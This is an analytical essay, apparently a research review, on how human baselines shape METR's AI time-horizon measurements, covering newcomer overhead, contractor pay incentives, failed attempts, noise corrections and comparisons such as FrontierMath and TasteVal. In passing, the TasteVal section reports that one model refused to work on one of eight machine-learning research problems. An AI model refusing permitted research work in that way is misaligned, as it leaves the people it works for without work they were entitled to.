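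Some partial evidence comes from elsewhere in the same paper. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, with rough estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors attempted four issues with estimates under 15 minutes, and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes that METR uses as a typical value for the category, but only about twice its upper limit. So newcomers seem to have been slower on other projects' code too, by an amount that depends heavily on how one reads the estimate. (On two issues with estimates of one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, in line with the estimate.)

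The closest thing to a new test is METR's *Research Update* (2025), which ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues came from METR's trial with experienced open-source developers and took the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. No contractors took part, but the results can still test the discount. With a horizon of about an hour and a slope of 0.6, the model should pass roughly 44% of 1.3-hour tasks. If its horizon in maintainers' time were 5 to 18 times shorter, it would pass only 6 to 17%.

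The AI passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19 to 57%. Maintainers' times therefore predicted its success well without adjustment. These projects are unusually well documented, and METR checked that none of the issues depended on private knowledge, so insiders may have had less of an advantage there than in METR's own repository.

The grading also differed. When METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the model's solutions by hand, they found none that the projects could merge without further work. The internal experiment used something close to this stricter standard throughout. Some of the apparent effect of context in 2025 may therefore have come from grading the models' work as a maintainer would, instead of running tests on it.

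A full replication would be expensive because it would need several maintainers and several contractors on every issue, including issues that take maintainers hours. METR did not time a contractor on the long issue. At 5 to 18 times the maintainer's 235 minutes, one contractor would need between 20 and 70 hours to finish it.

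## Why newcomers are slower, and what that does to the trend

There is no contractor time for METR's one long issue, so any estimate depends on how newcomers are assumed to be slower. If they always take about ten times as long as maintainers, a contractor would have needed 39 hours. If they instead lose about 80 minutes getting started and then work at the maintainer's pace, a contractor would have needed five and a quarter hours. Correcting for context moves a forecast by a year or two under the first assumption and by a couple of days under the second.

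### Where a newcomer's time goes

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts by their baseliners. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another). METR wrote these tasks to be self-contained, so people had no project to learn, but they could still spend as little as two and a half minutes of a ten-minute task working on the problem.

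AI systems need little of this extra time. They read a page of instructions in seconds and rarely need to look up a standard technique. If people spend seven minutes of a ten-minute task on the instructions, an agent that passes still gets credit for a ten-minute task.

METR kept this overhead out of its shortest tasks, which take only seconds. Its own employees did them in a purpose-built app, and timing started only after they had read the general instructions. The usual setup adds seconds to tens of seconds, which would dominate the measured time for a two-second task. METR's times therefore include reading for tasks longer than a minute but not for the shortest ones.

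Searching for the right file slows people in a way that AI systems may not share. In one METR task, the solver has to find a fact in a folder of research documents. Researchers made a harder version by replacing the folder names with random numbers and the file names with labels such as "final", and the human time rose from 24 minutes to 53. With a typical slope, the horizon formula predicts that this would cut o1's success rate from 34% to about 20%, but the rate rose to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report", and o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. In the harder version, the instructions were only to look through the folder, so o1 searched more broadly. This is one task and one 2024 model, but it shows that a change can double the human time without making the task harder for an AI system.

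Agents and contractors both lack a project's unwritten conventions. A contractor who notices the gap can ask someone, but the agents that Kwa and colleagues studied tended to guess. In one task, the instructions told them where to find the documentation for a programming interface, yet even the successful agents typically started by making up its addresses and read the documentation only after an error. Guessing does little harm when a wrong guess produces an error message, but code that breaks an unwritten convention usually still runs, so no error appears.

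### Two models of the handicap

The two calculations below use METR's figures to convert a horizon from newcomers' time to maintainers' time for work in a real repository. They are illustrations, not METR's own estimates.

The constant-multiplier model assumes that a newcomer takes k times as long as a maintainer on every task, so a horizon of h in newcomers' time is h/k in maintainers' time. Newman applies this discount. It doesn't change the doubling time, but it delays each milestone by log₂ k doublings. For k between 5 and 18, that is the 16 to 29 months already given for the original pace, or 8 to 15 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that METR (2026) found on its original suite for models since 2024.

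Starting from o1's 39-minute horizon, Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving every horizon would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. If the constant-multiplier model is right, the baseliners' lack of context affects a forecast much less than an error in the growth rate does.

The fixed-cost model assumes that a newcomer spends F extra minutes getting started on a task of any length, then works as fast as the maintainer. On the four issues for which METR timed both a contractor and a maintainer, the contractor took 64, 76, 88 and 93 minutes longer, so 80 is a reasonable value for F. The tasks an agent has a 50% chance of completing are the same whoever is timed, so a horizon of h minutes in newcomers' time becomes h − F in maintainers' time.

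| Horizon in newcomers' time | In maintainers' time, if newcomers are 5 to 18 times slower | In maintainers' time, if newcomers lose 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 110 minutes (o3) | 6 to 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 18 to 64 minutes | 4 hours |
| 16 hours (early Claude Mythos Preview) | 53 minutes to 3 hours 12 minutes | 14 hours 40 minutes |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 9 to 33 hours | 165 hours 40 minutes |

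If newcomers take a fixed 80 minutes longer on each task, subtracting that time cuts o3's time horizon by nearly three quarters but the 16-hour horizon by only 8%. With horizons doubling every seven months, they would reach one month only about two days later.

If newcomers need a fixed amount of extra time to get started, measuring in their time also changes the growth rate. Going from 110 minutes to 16 hours takes 3.1 doublings in newcomers' time but 4.9 in maintainers' time, because getting started made up most of the 110 minutes. A chart drawn in maintainers' time would start lower than METR's, climb faster and eventually merge with it. Under this model, METR's use of newcomers would overstate the early horizons and understate how fast AI is improving, so a critic who thinks it exaggerates the improvement would be wrong.

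An 80-minute overhead can't apply to METR's own test tasks, because many of them take contractors only a few minutes in total. Judging by the recordings, the overhead on these tasks usually seems to be about 1 to 11 minutes.

### Checking the models against timings

METR's four pairs of times barely show whether newcomers take a multiple of the maintainer's time or a fixed amount longer, because the maintainer took five minutes on three of the four issues. Those three fit either a multiplier of about 16 or a fixed addition of about 76 minutes. Only issue 8, which took the maintainer 20 minutes, can separate the two explanations. For that issue, the multiplier predicts more than five hours and the fixed addition predicts 96 minutes. The contractor took 113 minutes and handed in work that needed what the scoring scale calls minor changes. For the multiplier to be right, those changes would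 have had to take another three and a half hours.

A fixed delay combined with a constant slowdown also fits the data. On a straight line fitted to the same four issues, a newcomer loses about 70 minutes and then takes 2.1 minutes for each of the maintainer's. The 2.1 depends on one issue, and it is a minimum because the contractor had not finished. If it held on long tasks, AI would reach a one-month horizon seven or eight months later at the original pace.

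The SWE-bench Verified timings cover a wider range of task lengths. The next table compares the contractors' times with the annotators' estimates. It uses the geometric mean of each time band's limits as the typical time, as METR did.

| Annotators' band | Typical time for an engineer who knows the code a little | Contractors' average | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (4 issues) | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes | 8.4 | 29 minutes |
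| 1 to 4 hours (2 issues) | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes | 1.1 | 12 minutes |

Contractors needed a little over two hours for the long issues. If the ratio of 8.4 had held, they would have needed about 17 hours. Assuming a fixed 29 extra minutes instead gives 149 minutes, which is close to the measured time.

The familiar engineer's times are guesses within wide bands, so a constant multiplier is only just possible. Every short issue would have to take that engineer the full 15 minutes and every long one only 60, which would make both ratios 2.2, much smaller than 5 to 18. The "fixed" extra time also varies widely. One contractor finished a short issue in 8 minutes and another took 84, so we can say at most that the extra time does not grow with the length of the task.

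Kwa and colleagues used the annotators' times on the same benchmark to calculate horizons for six models, and these doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. If newcomers' times were a constant multiple of the annotators' times, the two doubling times would be equal. Kwa and colleagues suggest that annotators underestimated how long newcomers need on the easiest issues, which makes weak models look weaker than they are and steepens the trend. This would happen if newcomers needed a fixed amount of extra time on every issue, because that time would be a larger share of the total on easy issues.

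| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified, annotators' times | The same, plus 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 10.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 14.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes | 25.9 minutes |
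| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes | 60.2 minutes |

The last column is again an illustration. Nine minutes is the overhead that makes growth from Claude 3 Opus to o1 the same on both sets of tasks. It also brings all six horizons within a factor of 1.7 of METR's, compared with a factor of up to 7.8 for the raw figures.

However, nine minutes of start-up time is less than a third of the 29 minutes that the contractors' times imply, and assuming 29 minutes would overcorrect, making growth on SWE-bench Verified about half as fast as on METR's tasks. Start-up time also can't explain why o1's horizon is longer when measured with the annotators' times than on METR's tasks, so something else must differ. The SWE-bench Verified results came from the benchmark's official records, not from METR's own runs, and its issues come from well-known public projects whose code the models may have seen in training.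 The comparison therefore supports the idea that newcomers need start-up time, which matters most on short tasks, but it doesn't establish how much they need.

The error could double the apparent growth rate here because the six models cover only 2.6 doublings on METR's tasks. METR points out that its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so an error that varies with task length affects the long-run trend much less.

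### Short tasks, where human time predicts little

In their October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in the relationship between difficulty and human time, for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and it held up on data that the fit had not used. They divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Fitting a curve to the relationship gave better predictions on all 12 of their measures than a straight-line version of METR's formula. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely those of the GPT-4 era. Some of those systems' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, while the strongest systems' horizons barely change.

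Newcomers' overhead could produce this flat stretch, but only if it varies from task to task. If every task took the same five minutes of reading, a task timed at six minutes would involve one minute of real work and a task timed at ten minutes would involve five, so difficulty would climb steeply with measured time. If the reading varies, one ten-minute task may be eight minutes of reading and two of work while another is the reverse, so measured time is a poor guide to either amount. The shares of 25 to 75% in METR's recordings suggest this kind of variation. Varying overhead is a plausible cause, but the reanalysis does not test it.

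Short human times predict AI performance poorly for at least one other reason. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on tasks done through a computer's screen and compares the results with estimated times for a skilled user. Of the tasks that would take the user over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those under 30 minutes. The short tasks stayed hard when they demanded close visual attention or precise timing. A skilled user does these things without effort, so the user's time can be short on a task that is hard for agents, even when that time includes no overhead.

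Either way, the flat stretch weakens one argument against using maintainers' times, that they predicted the models' results poorly on METR's five-minute issues. Contractors' times also barely predict the models' results on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes in METR's own suite, which has far more tasks. The poor prediction may be due more to the tasks being short than to whose times are used.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without using human times, and rescaled the scores to fit METR's scale. The results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart is therefore a good record of rising ability on these tasks, and its exponential shape does not depend on the flat stretch. The time labels are less reliable. Saying that GPT-4 has a four-minute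 horizon conveys little when tasks of 4 and 15 minutes are about equally hard. The relationship between task length and difficulty also may not stay close to linear beyond about 30 hours, where METR's January suite runs out of tasks.

### Whether an AI system can learn a project as a new hire does

Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect the handicap to disappear on long tasks. They chose one working month as their milestone partly because new hires begin to finish onboarding and produce economic value at around that point. An AI system that can do a month's work could therefore spend part of that time learning the project, as an employee does, and then do both high-context and low-context work.

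In the terms of the fixed-cost model, onboarding becomes part of the task. Suppose learning a project takes a month, or 167 hours, and the job itself then takes another 40. A newcomer needs 207 hours, so an agent with a 207-hour horizon would have an even chance of doing both. For a job that is itself a month long, the horizon would have to reach 334 hours. That is one doubling beyond the one-month milestone, or seven months at the original pace, which falls between the two days and the 16 to 29 months calculated above. (Onboarding can take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, so the month is only a round number.)

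An employee has to learn the context only once, but an agent that starts each job with no memory of the last one would have to relearn it every time. That might not take long, since agents read much faster than people.

The weak step in this argument is inferring from a long horizon that an AI system can learn a project. A task can be long without requiring the agent to discover anything undocumented, and METR designs its tasks that way. METR also notes that most human work lasting months requires collaboration, whereas none of its tasks involve interacting with a person. It says its tasks can't determine whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system could replace a person for three years with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job with no feedback.

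In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, a programmer who blogs as ezyang describes how a very senior engineer hired to lead a project of several years gets up to speed. The engineer starts by reading the code and documents, talking to people, sitting in with whoever is handling live faults and taking on small starter tasks. An AI system could get the same background in three ways. Someone could write it all into the prompt, but they would have to do that again for each project. They could instead instruct the agent in how to find things out, though some answers exist only in colleagues' heads. Or the system could go on learning as it works. ezyang thinks even this would often be no quicker than a person, because nobody can learn from putting a feature into production before doing it.

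An AI agent does the reading part of onboarding far faster than a person. The benefit is limited because the agent has to wait as long as anyone else for users to complain about a release.

Another objection is that much of what maintainers know has never been written down. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a 2026 forum post by a programmer with nearly 15 years' experience, gives examples such as a decision made in a meeting, a change that another team would resist, or a module people leave alone because three attempts to change it went badly wrong. The programmer argues that asking employees to write everything down would not work, because it would take millions of words and they would still omit what they have never consciously thought about. Maintainers use this knowledge without having to look it up, and often without noticing.

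If that is right, the fixed-cost model misses part of the handicap. Knowledge that shapes every decision helps throughout a project, so a newcomer without it falls further behind, or does worse work, with each hour. This part of the handicap is closer to a multiplier. For example, people who give a coding agent a task usually describe what the software should do but not how fast it must load or how much traffic it must handle. The programmer describes the result as isolated patches that solve the immediate problem but make the code harder to maintain.

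The SWE-bench Verified timings are the best evidence against a multiplier, but they can't rule out one of this kind. SWE-bench Verified includes only issues that were well specified and that a program could check, which removes most of the need for unwritten knowledge. A contractor who broke a project's unwritten rules could still pass the tests in two hours. The contractor on METR's issue 8 had to pass a maintainer's review instead, and did not. The line fitted to METR's four issues has a slope of at least 2.1.

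The programmer also describes an optimistic case much like Albanie's, in which future agents take in a company's whole written record, either by reading it at the start of a job or by learning from it permanently. The agents could then recover many of the reasons behind old decisions, though not those behind decisions made in unrecorded meetings. Young companies may have an advantage because they can insist on written records from the beginning.

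ezyang expects METR's trend to break at the point where a job needs more context than the software around a model can supply. If that happens, METR's chart may well not show it, because its tasks come with the context they need. The break would appear first in records of real work, such as OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks, where agents already reach the 50% mark at much shorter lengths than on METR's suite.

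## Who is recruited, how they are paid and how their results are combined

People who are equally new to a task take very different amounts of time to finish it. Using tasks that several contractors finished, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual times fall between about a third of the task's true length and three times that length. If a task takes METR's typical contractor two hours, one person's recorded time will usually be between 40 minutes and six hours. METR's estimate of a task's length therefore depends heavily on whom it hired, what made them hurry or give up, and how it combined their few recorded times.

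### METR's contractors and what they earned

The human times in the original chart come from different people at different task lengths. METR's own employees supplied the times for tasks that take seconds, and 236 of their 249 attempts succeeded. Contractors supplied the times for the HCAST tasks. The software engineers among them had more experience than the machine-learning and cybersecurity specialists. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

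For the RE-Bench problems, people from the same pool had a fixed eight hours and were told to score as high as they could. They could use AI tools on these problems, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised their scores. Their average score is the pass mark, so any help from AI made the problems harder for the agents to pass.

Witkin, drawing on METR's HCAST paper, reports that METR found the suite's 140 contract engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. They made about four attempts each and earned $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who completed a task also got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person got a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

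Suppose a contractor earns $80 an hour and the average time is two hours. Success then adds $80, and being fastest adds another $160.

| What happens | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 1 hour, the fastest time | $320 | $320 |
| Succeeds in 1.5 hours, not the fastest | $200 | $133 |
| Succeeds in 3 hours | $320 | $107 |
| Gives up after 30 minutes | $40 | $80 |
| Works for 4 hours and fails | $320 | $80 |

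A contractor with no other work lined up earns more by taking three hours on a task than by taking an hour and a half. A contractor with other tasks waiting does better by finishing quickly, or by abandoning a task that is going badly, because each new task offers another chance at a bonus. The same pay scheme could therefore make successful contractors take longer while encouraging others to quit.

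### Why only successful attempts count

Of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. METR ignores the failures when it sets a task's length, partly because using them properly would take many more attempts per task than it had. It would have to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with time spent.

Kwa and colleagues also wanted to exclude failures that have no equivalent in an AI model. Many contractors seemed to fail because they lacked expertise for the task, or because they gave up for unclear reasons, possibly after an interruption or out of boredom. The pay scheme encouraged some of this, since contractors could guess quickly or quit early and move on to a task with higher expected earnings.

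Someone had completed each task at least once, but many of those people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, so METR left their times out of the baseline. It used those runs, and the times for similar tasks, when it had to estimate a task's length.

Ignoring failures makes tasks look shorter. Suppose three contractors attempt a task. One finishes in an hour, another in two, and the third gives up after four. METR would record the geometric mean of one and two hours, 1.4 hours. But the third contractor would evidently have needed more than four hours. Even if we count that attempt as exactly four, the geometric mean is two hours, or 41% longer. Survival analysis, a set of methods developed for medical trials in which some patients are still alive at the end, is more careful because it treats the failed attempt as "more than four hours".

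A failed attempt is informative only if the person kept trying. If the third contractor had quit after ten minutes, we would learn only that the task takes that person more than ten minutes.

Kwa and colleagues expect the shortening to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the contractors succeeded. If so, the error lowers the estimated time horizons of the strongest models most, and METR may be underestimating how fast AI is improving.

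The failures also gave METR's contractors a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours when METR scored them as if they were an AI system, fitting its usual curve to their successes and failures. That is surprisingly short, because METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, and a person with that much time should have a horizon of about eight hours.

On the curve, the human baseliners have a 29% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The failures include people who could not do the task and people who stopped because the pay made another task more attractive, and the calculation does not separate the two groups. Kwa and colleagues therefore consider the baseliners' 1.5-hour horizon artificially low. Taken at face value, it would mean that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken the people whose working times define the scale.

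### Witkin's criticism and METR's replies

Witkin objects that METR had only about three successful attempts per task, many of them by the same people, and that it recruited these people from its own network. Witkin argues that METR therefore can't say how long tasks take "humans" on the basis of "a few of your LinkedIn connections". Witkin reports that METR did not comment before the essay came out. METR's note on the limits of its method does not mention the essay but discusses some of the same problems.

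In that note, METR describes its baseliners as skilled professionals, accepts that its choices about human times were judgment calls, and says that applying them consistently mattered most. This is a reasonable defence of the trend but a weaker one of the individual horizons. To measure how fast AI is improving, METR needs baseliners of about the same standard for short and long tasks, but they don't need to represent all programmers.

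It is also hard to tell whether the choice of participants makes the times too short or too long. People METR's employees know professionally are probably better than the average programmer, which would make the times too short. But the researchers who built HCAST acknowledged that contractors sometimes got tasks only loosely related to their expertise, which would make the times too long. Witkin cites the maintainer experiment as evidence that the times are too long, but it does not settle the question because it did not include average programmers who were also new to the task.

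Witkin argues that METR's hourly pay rewarded people for taking longer, when time was what METR was measuring. Most software engineers earn salaries, so hourly pay does not reproduce their usual incentives. Only one person per task could win the speed bonus, and Witkin thinks most of the others would have earned more by going slowly. This is true of the contractor in the table who takes three hours instead of one and a half, but only if that contractor had nothing better to do with the extra time. Kwa and colleagues thought their contractors were quitting early to reach other tasks, which suggests that at least some of them had something better to do. Paying a second group a flat fee per task would show how much hourly pay matters.

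A third complaint is about the shaded band around METR's trend line, which shows statistical uncertainty. METR calculates it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the agents' runs, keeping the human times fixed. Witkin says intervals for the human times would be "enormous". METR replies in its note that adding random errors to the human times made little difference in its sensitivity analysis. Both statements can be true, since large errors in the times for individual tasks can mostly average out over a whole suite.

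Averaging over more tasks reduces only errors that are independent of one another. It will not help if all the contractors are slower than the people a reader cares about.

### How much errors in the human times matter

ErnestScribbler measured both kinds of error in the reanalysis of 29 November 2026. The reanalysis adds uncertainty to the human times to account for failed attempts, small numbers of people, and tasks whose times METR had to estimate.

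The following table puts these results beside METR's own estimates.

| Change to the human times | Effect |
|---|---|
| Treat them as uncertain (ErnestScribbler) | Confidence intervals for horizons become 14% wider |
| Assume they are all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ (ErnestScribbler) | Horizons become 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Count failed attempts (ErnestScribbler) | Horizons become 28 to 47% longer |
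| Use the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean (METR) | Average times become about 25% longer |
| Cap every task at eight hours (METR) | Recent models' horizons become 10 to 15% shorter |
| Estimate what the horizons would be without noise in the human times (METR) | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon becomes about 36% shorter, and horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 barely change |

The 14% figure is a partial answer to Witkin's objection. The uncertainty in any one task's time is large, but including it in METR's calculation widens the confidence intervals only slightly, because they were already very wide and the errors on different tasks partly cancel.

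The factor of 2.3 supports Witkin's broader point about whom METR recruited. METR estimates that the variation between attempts has a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about 2.2, so the reanalysis roughly shows what would happen if METR had recruited only people like its fastest or slowest sixth. An eight-hour horizon could become three and a half hours or eighteen. Collecting more completion times from the same pool would not remove this uncertainty, which would require a better description of the pool or a different pool.

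ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% because counting failures changes the trend only slightly. The effect would be largest if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%. The newest model would then gain a fifth of a doubling relative to the oldest, while the trend from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes spans nearly 12 doublings.

METR's correction for noise affects recent models much more than old ones. The longest times in any set of noisy measurements are likely to be too long, because they include some tasks where somebody was unusually slow or guessed too high. Most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated lengths, which are noisier than measured ones. METR found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for individual attempts.

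To estimate how noise in the human times affects the horizons, METR added more random noise, refitted the curves and extrapolated the change in the horizons back to zero noise. The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR is very unsure of this figure and cannot rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. When it added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled.

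Correcting for failures lengthens the strongest models' horizons, while correcting for noise shortens them. Multiplying a 28 to 47% increase by METR's central range of reductions for Claude Opus 4.6, 25 to 40%, gives a horizon between 23% shorter and 10% longer than the published one. This estimate is rough because the two corrections probably overlap, but it suggests that METR's published figure is not obviously too high or too low for its own pool of contractors.

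Stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias. If stronger baseliners did take the harder tasks, METR's long tasks look shorter than they would for a typical contractor. Randomly assigning people to tasks would still leave some of this bias, because METR keeps only successful attempts. Suppose half the contractors know a technique and finish a task in two hours, while the other half would need ten hours and give up. METR would record two hours, but the geometric mean for the whole group would be about four and a half.

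Witkin worries about the opposite error, that METR's human baselines could exaggerate the pace of AI progress. Short tasks have a fairly stable minimum time, but a specialist might do a "long" task much faster than the contractors METR happened to recruit.

Either error would change the estimate of the recent trend. On METR's January 2026 suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings. If the human times near 320 minutes should be twice as long, the rise would be 7.5 doublings, and METR's doubling time since 2023 would drop from 131 days to roughly 115. If they should be half as long, the doubling time would increase to roughly 155 days. That increase is larger than any change ErnestScribbler found, but progress would still be very fast. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether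 harder tasks had stronger baseliners.

### Comparing AI with how often people succeed

METR's 50% horizon measures task length by how long people take, but it sets a fixed success rate for the AI system. A human-relative horizon is instead the task length at which the system starts to succeed less often than the contractors did. The human baseline therefore determines both the task lengths and the success rate the system must match.

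An independent analysis applied this idea to METR's fitted curves. The calculation is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. An even chance is 0 and a 90% chance is about 2.2. In log-odds, METR's formula is a straight line that falls by a fixed amount, β, each time the task length doubles.

On one-minute tasks, the contractors' fitted log-odds of success are 2.55, a 93% chance, and they fall by 0.39 each time task length doubles. GPT-5's start higher, at 4.1, but fall faster, by 0.58. Its lead of 1.55 therefore shrinks by 0.19 with each doubling and disappears after about eight doublings, at 269 minutes, or roughly four and a half hours. On longer tasks the contractors are more reliable.

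Claude Opus 4.5 starts at about 3.3, so its lead on one-minute tasks is only about 0.76. But its line falls only slightly faster than the contractors' line, so the lead shrinks by just under 0.02 each time the task length doubles. The lead would disappear after almost 39 doublings, when a task would take 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

The next calculation assumes better-motivated people. It leaves the contractors' performance on one-minute tasks unchanged but raises their success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 50%. Their line now falls by only 0.26 per doubling of task length. Claude's lead still starts at 0.76 but now shrinks by about 0.15 per doubling, so it lasts for just over five doublings. The human-relative horizon becomes 35.9 minutes.

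The next table shows the chance of success that each line gives for four task lengths. Claude's results are the same in both comparisons.

| Task length | METR's contractors | Claude Opus 4.5 | Hypothetical stronger people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 96% | 93% |
| 36 minutes | 64% | 77% | 77% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 33% | 50% |

The horizon falls so far because it is the point where two nearly parallel lines cross, and a small change in the slope of either line moves that point very far. The longest tasks in METR's suite take about 30 hours, so 444 billion minutes is an extrapolation far beyond any task that a person or an AI system attempted. The data support the narrower conclusion that Claude Opus 4.5 was more reliable than METR's contractors at every length METR tested.

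Changing the human baseline can also reverse the ranking of two AI systems. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is far behind Claude Opus 4.5 when measured against the contractors, with a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, but slightly ahead when measured against the stronger people, with a horizon of 39.4 minutes.

The stronger people are hypothetical, and 50% is a round number rather than a measurement. Nobody knows how often METR's contractors would have completed the 16-hour tasks with a large fixed reward for success and no other work to go to. The analysis projected that AI would overtake the contractors at every task length around the middle of 2026, and the stronger people about half a year later. Within months, a model matched the 50% horizon assumed for the stronger people. In May 2026, an early Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours on METR's newer suite, though METR regards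 measurements beyond that length as unreliable.

### Average, best and combined results

Researchers can combine several people's results on the same problems into one human score in different ways. In a 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave 23 problems from FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics questions, to about 40 people in eight teams. The participants included specialists and exceptional undergraduates, and each team had four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19% of the problems, while the eight teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from that spring, solved 22%.

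The average team solved between four and five problems, the model solved five, and the teams combined solved eight. The model's lead over the average team is too small to mean much.

Each additional team gives people another chance to solve a problem and can raise the combined score but never lower it, so the score depends on how many teams take part. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, eight teams would together solve about 81% of them. They solved only 35%, so they must mostly have solved the same problems. A fairer comparison would also combine eight attempts by the model, although the model might well fail on the same problems each time.

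The average team score shows how a typical group of strong mathematicians would do in an afternoon. The combined score is closer to what a mathematics department could do if its members worked on every problem separately and someone could recognize a correct answer. A company choosing between one consultant and an AI system would want the average, while someone testing whether AI can solve problems that no available person can would want the combined score.

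*TasteVal* uses the best human attempt as its human baseline. It tests how well a researcher, who may be a person or an AI model, designs machine-learning experiments and interprets their results. On each of eight problems, the researcher describes experiments in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code and runs them. Work ends when the experiments have used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. People and models have the same agent and limits, so coding skill makes little difference.

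The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Paid reading time before they started gave them an advantage, and so did the scoring. The human baseline on each of the eight problems is the best of about three attempts, while a model's score is the average of six.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a given result and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was more efficient than the best expert. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's on average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven problems it did not refuse to work on, but its interval is 0.76 to 3.81, so chance could explain its lead.

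To illustrate the effect of taking the best attempt, suppose these experts' efficiency varied as much as the times of METR's contractors. The best of three would then typically be about 1.9 times as efficient as the average expert, and Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier against an average expert would be more than 4. The real figure may be quite different, because the experts had all prepared and *TasteVal* picks the best attempt by its final score, not by its efficiency.

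A strong human baseline also matters because, once a model has passed the best human score, its multiplier depends on how quickly it reached that score, not on how much further it went. Models would reach that point sooner against weaker people. To reduce this problem, the researchers also compare newer models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the results back into human units. They warn that baseliners with a different level of skill could change the trend as well as individual multipliers.

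The trend depends on the measure used, even when the people are the same. The best models' compute multipliers, which reflect how quickly they match the best expert, have doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by the final result, regardless of computing used, the models' performance relative to the best expert has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

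### Sampling ordinary adults

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, which avoids having to choose among experts. They want to sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. They set a minimum education level because real situations call on knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. The adults would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system.

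According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the median of the human sample in at least one of their ten mental faculties would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample in every faculty.

Being above the median in all ten faculties is a demanding standard, and most adults would fall below the median in at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet the standard. The real share would be larger because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A system that met the standard would be more evenly capable than a typical adult, even if it scored only slightly above the median in each faculty.

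They also consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The same problem applies to *TasteVal*'s baseline. An average stabilizes as more people take part, but the best result tends to keep rising and can depend on whether one exceptional person signed up. Percentiles are more stable, but estimating the 99th takes hundreds of people per task, which is feasible for a memory test but not for a problem that needs 40 hours on a graphics processor.

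Burnell and colleagues recommend separate tests of the actual work before anyone deploys a system for a particular job.

### Letting people look things up

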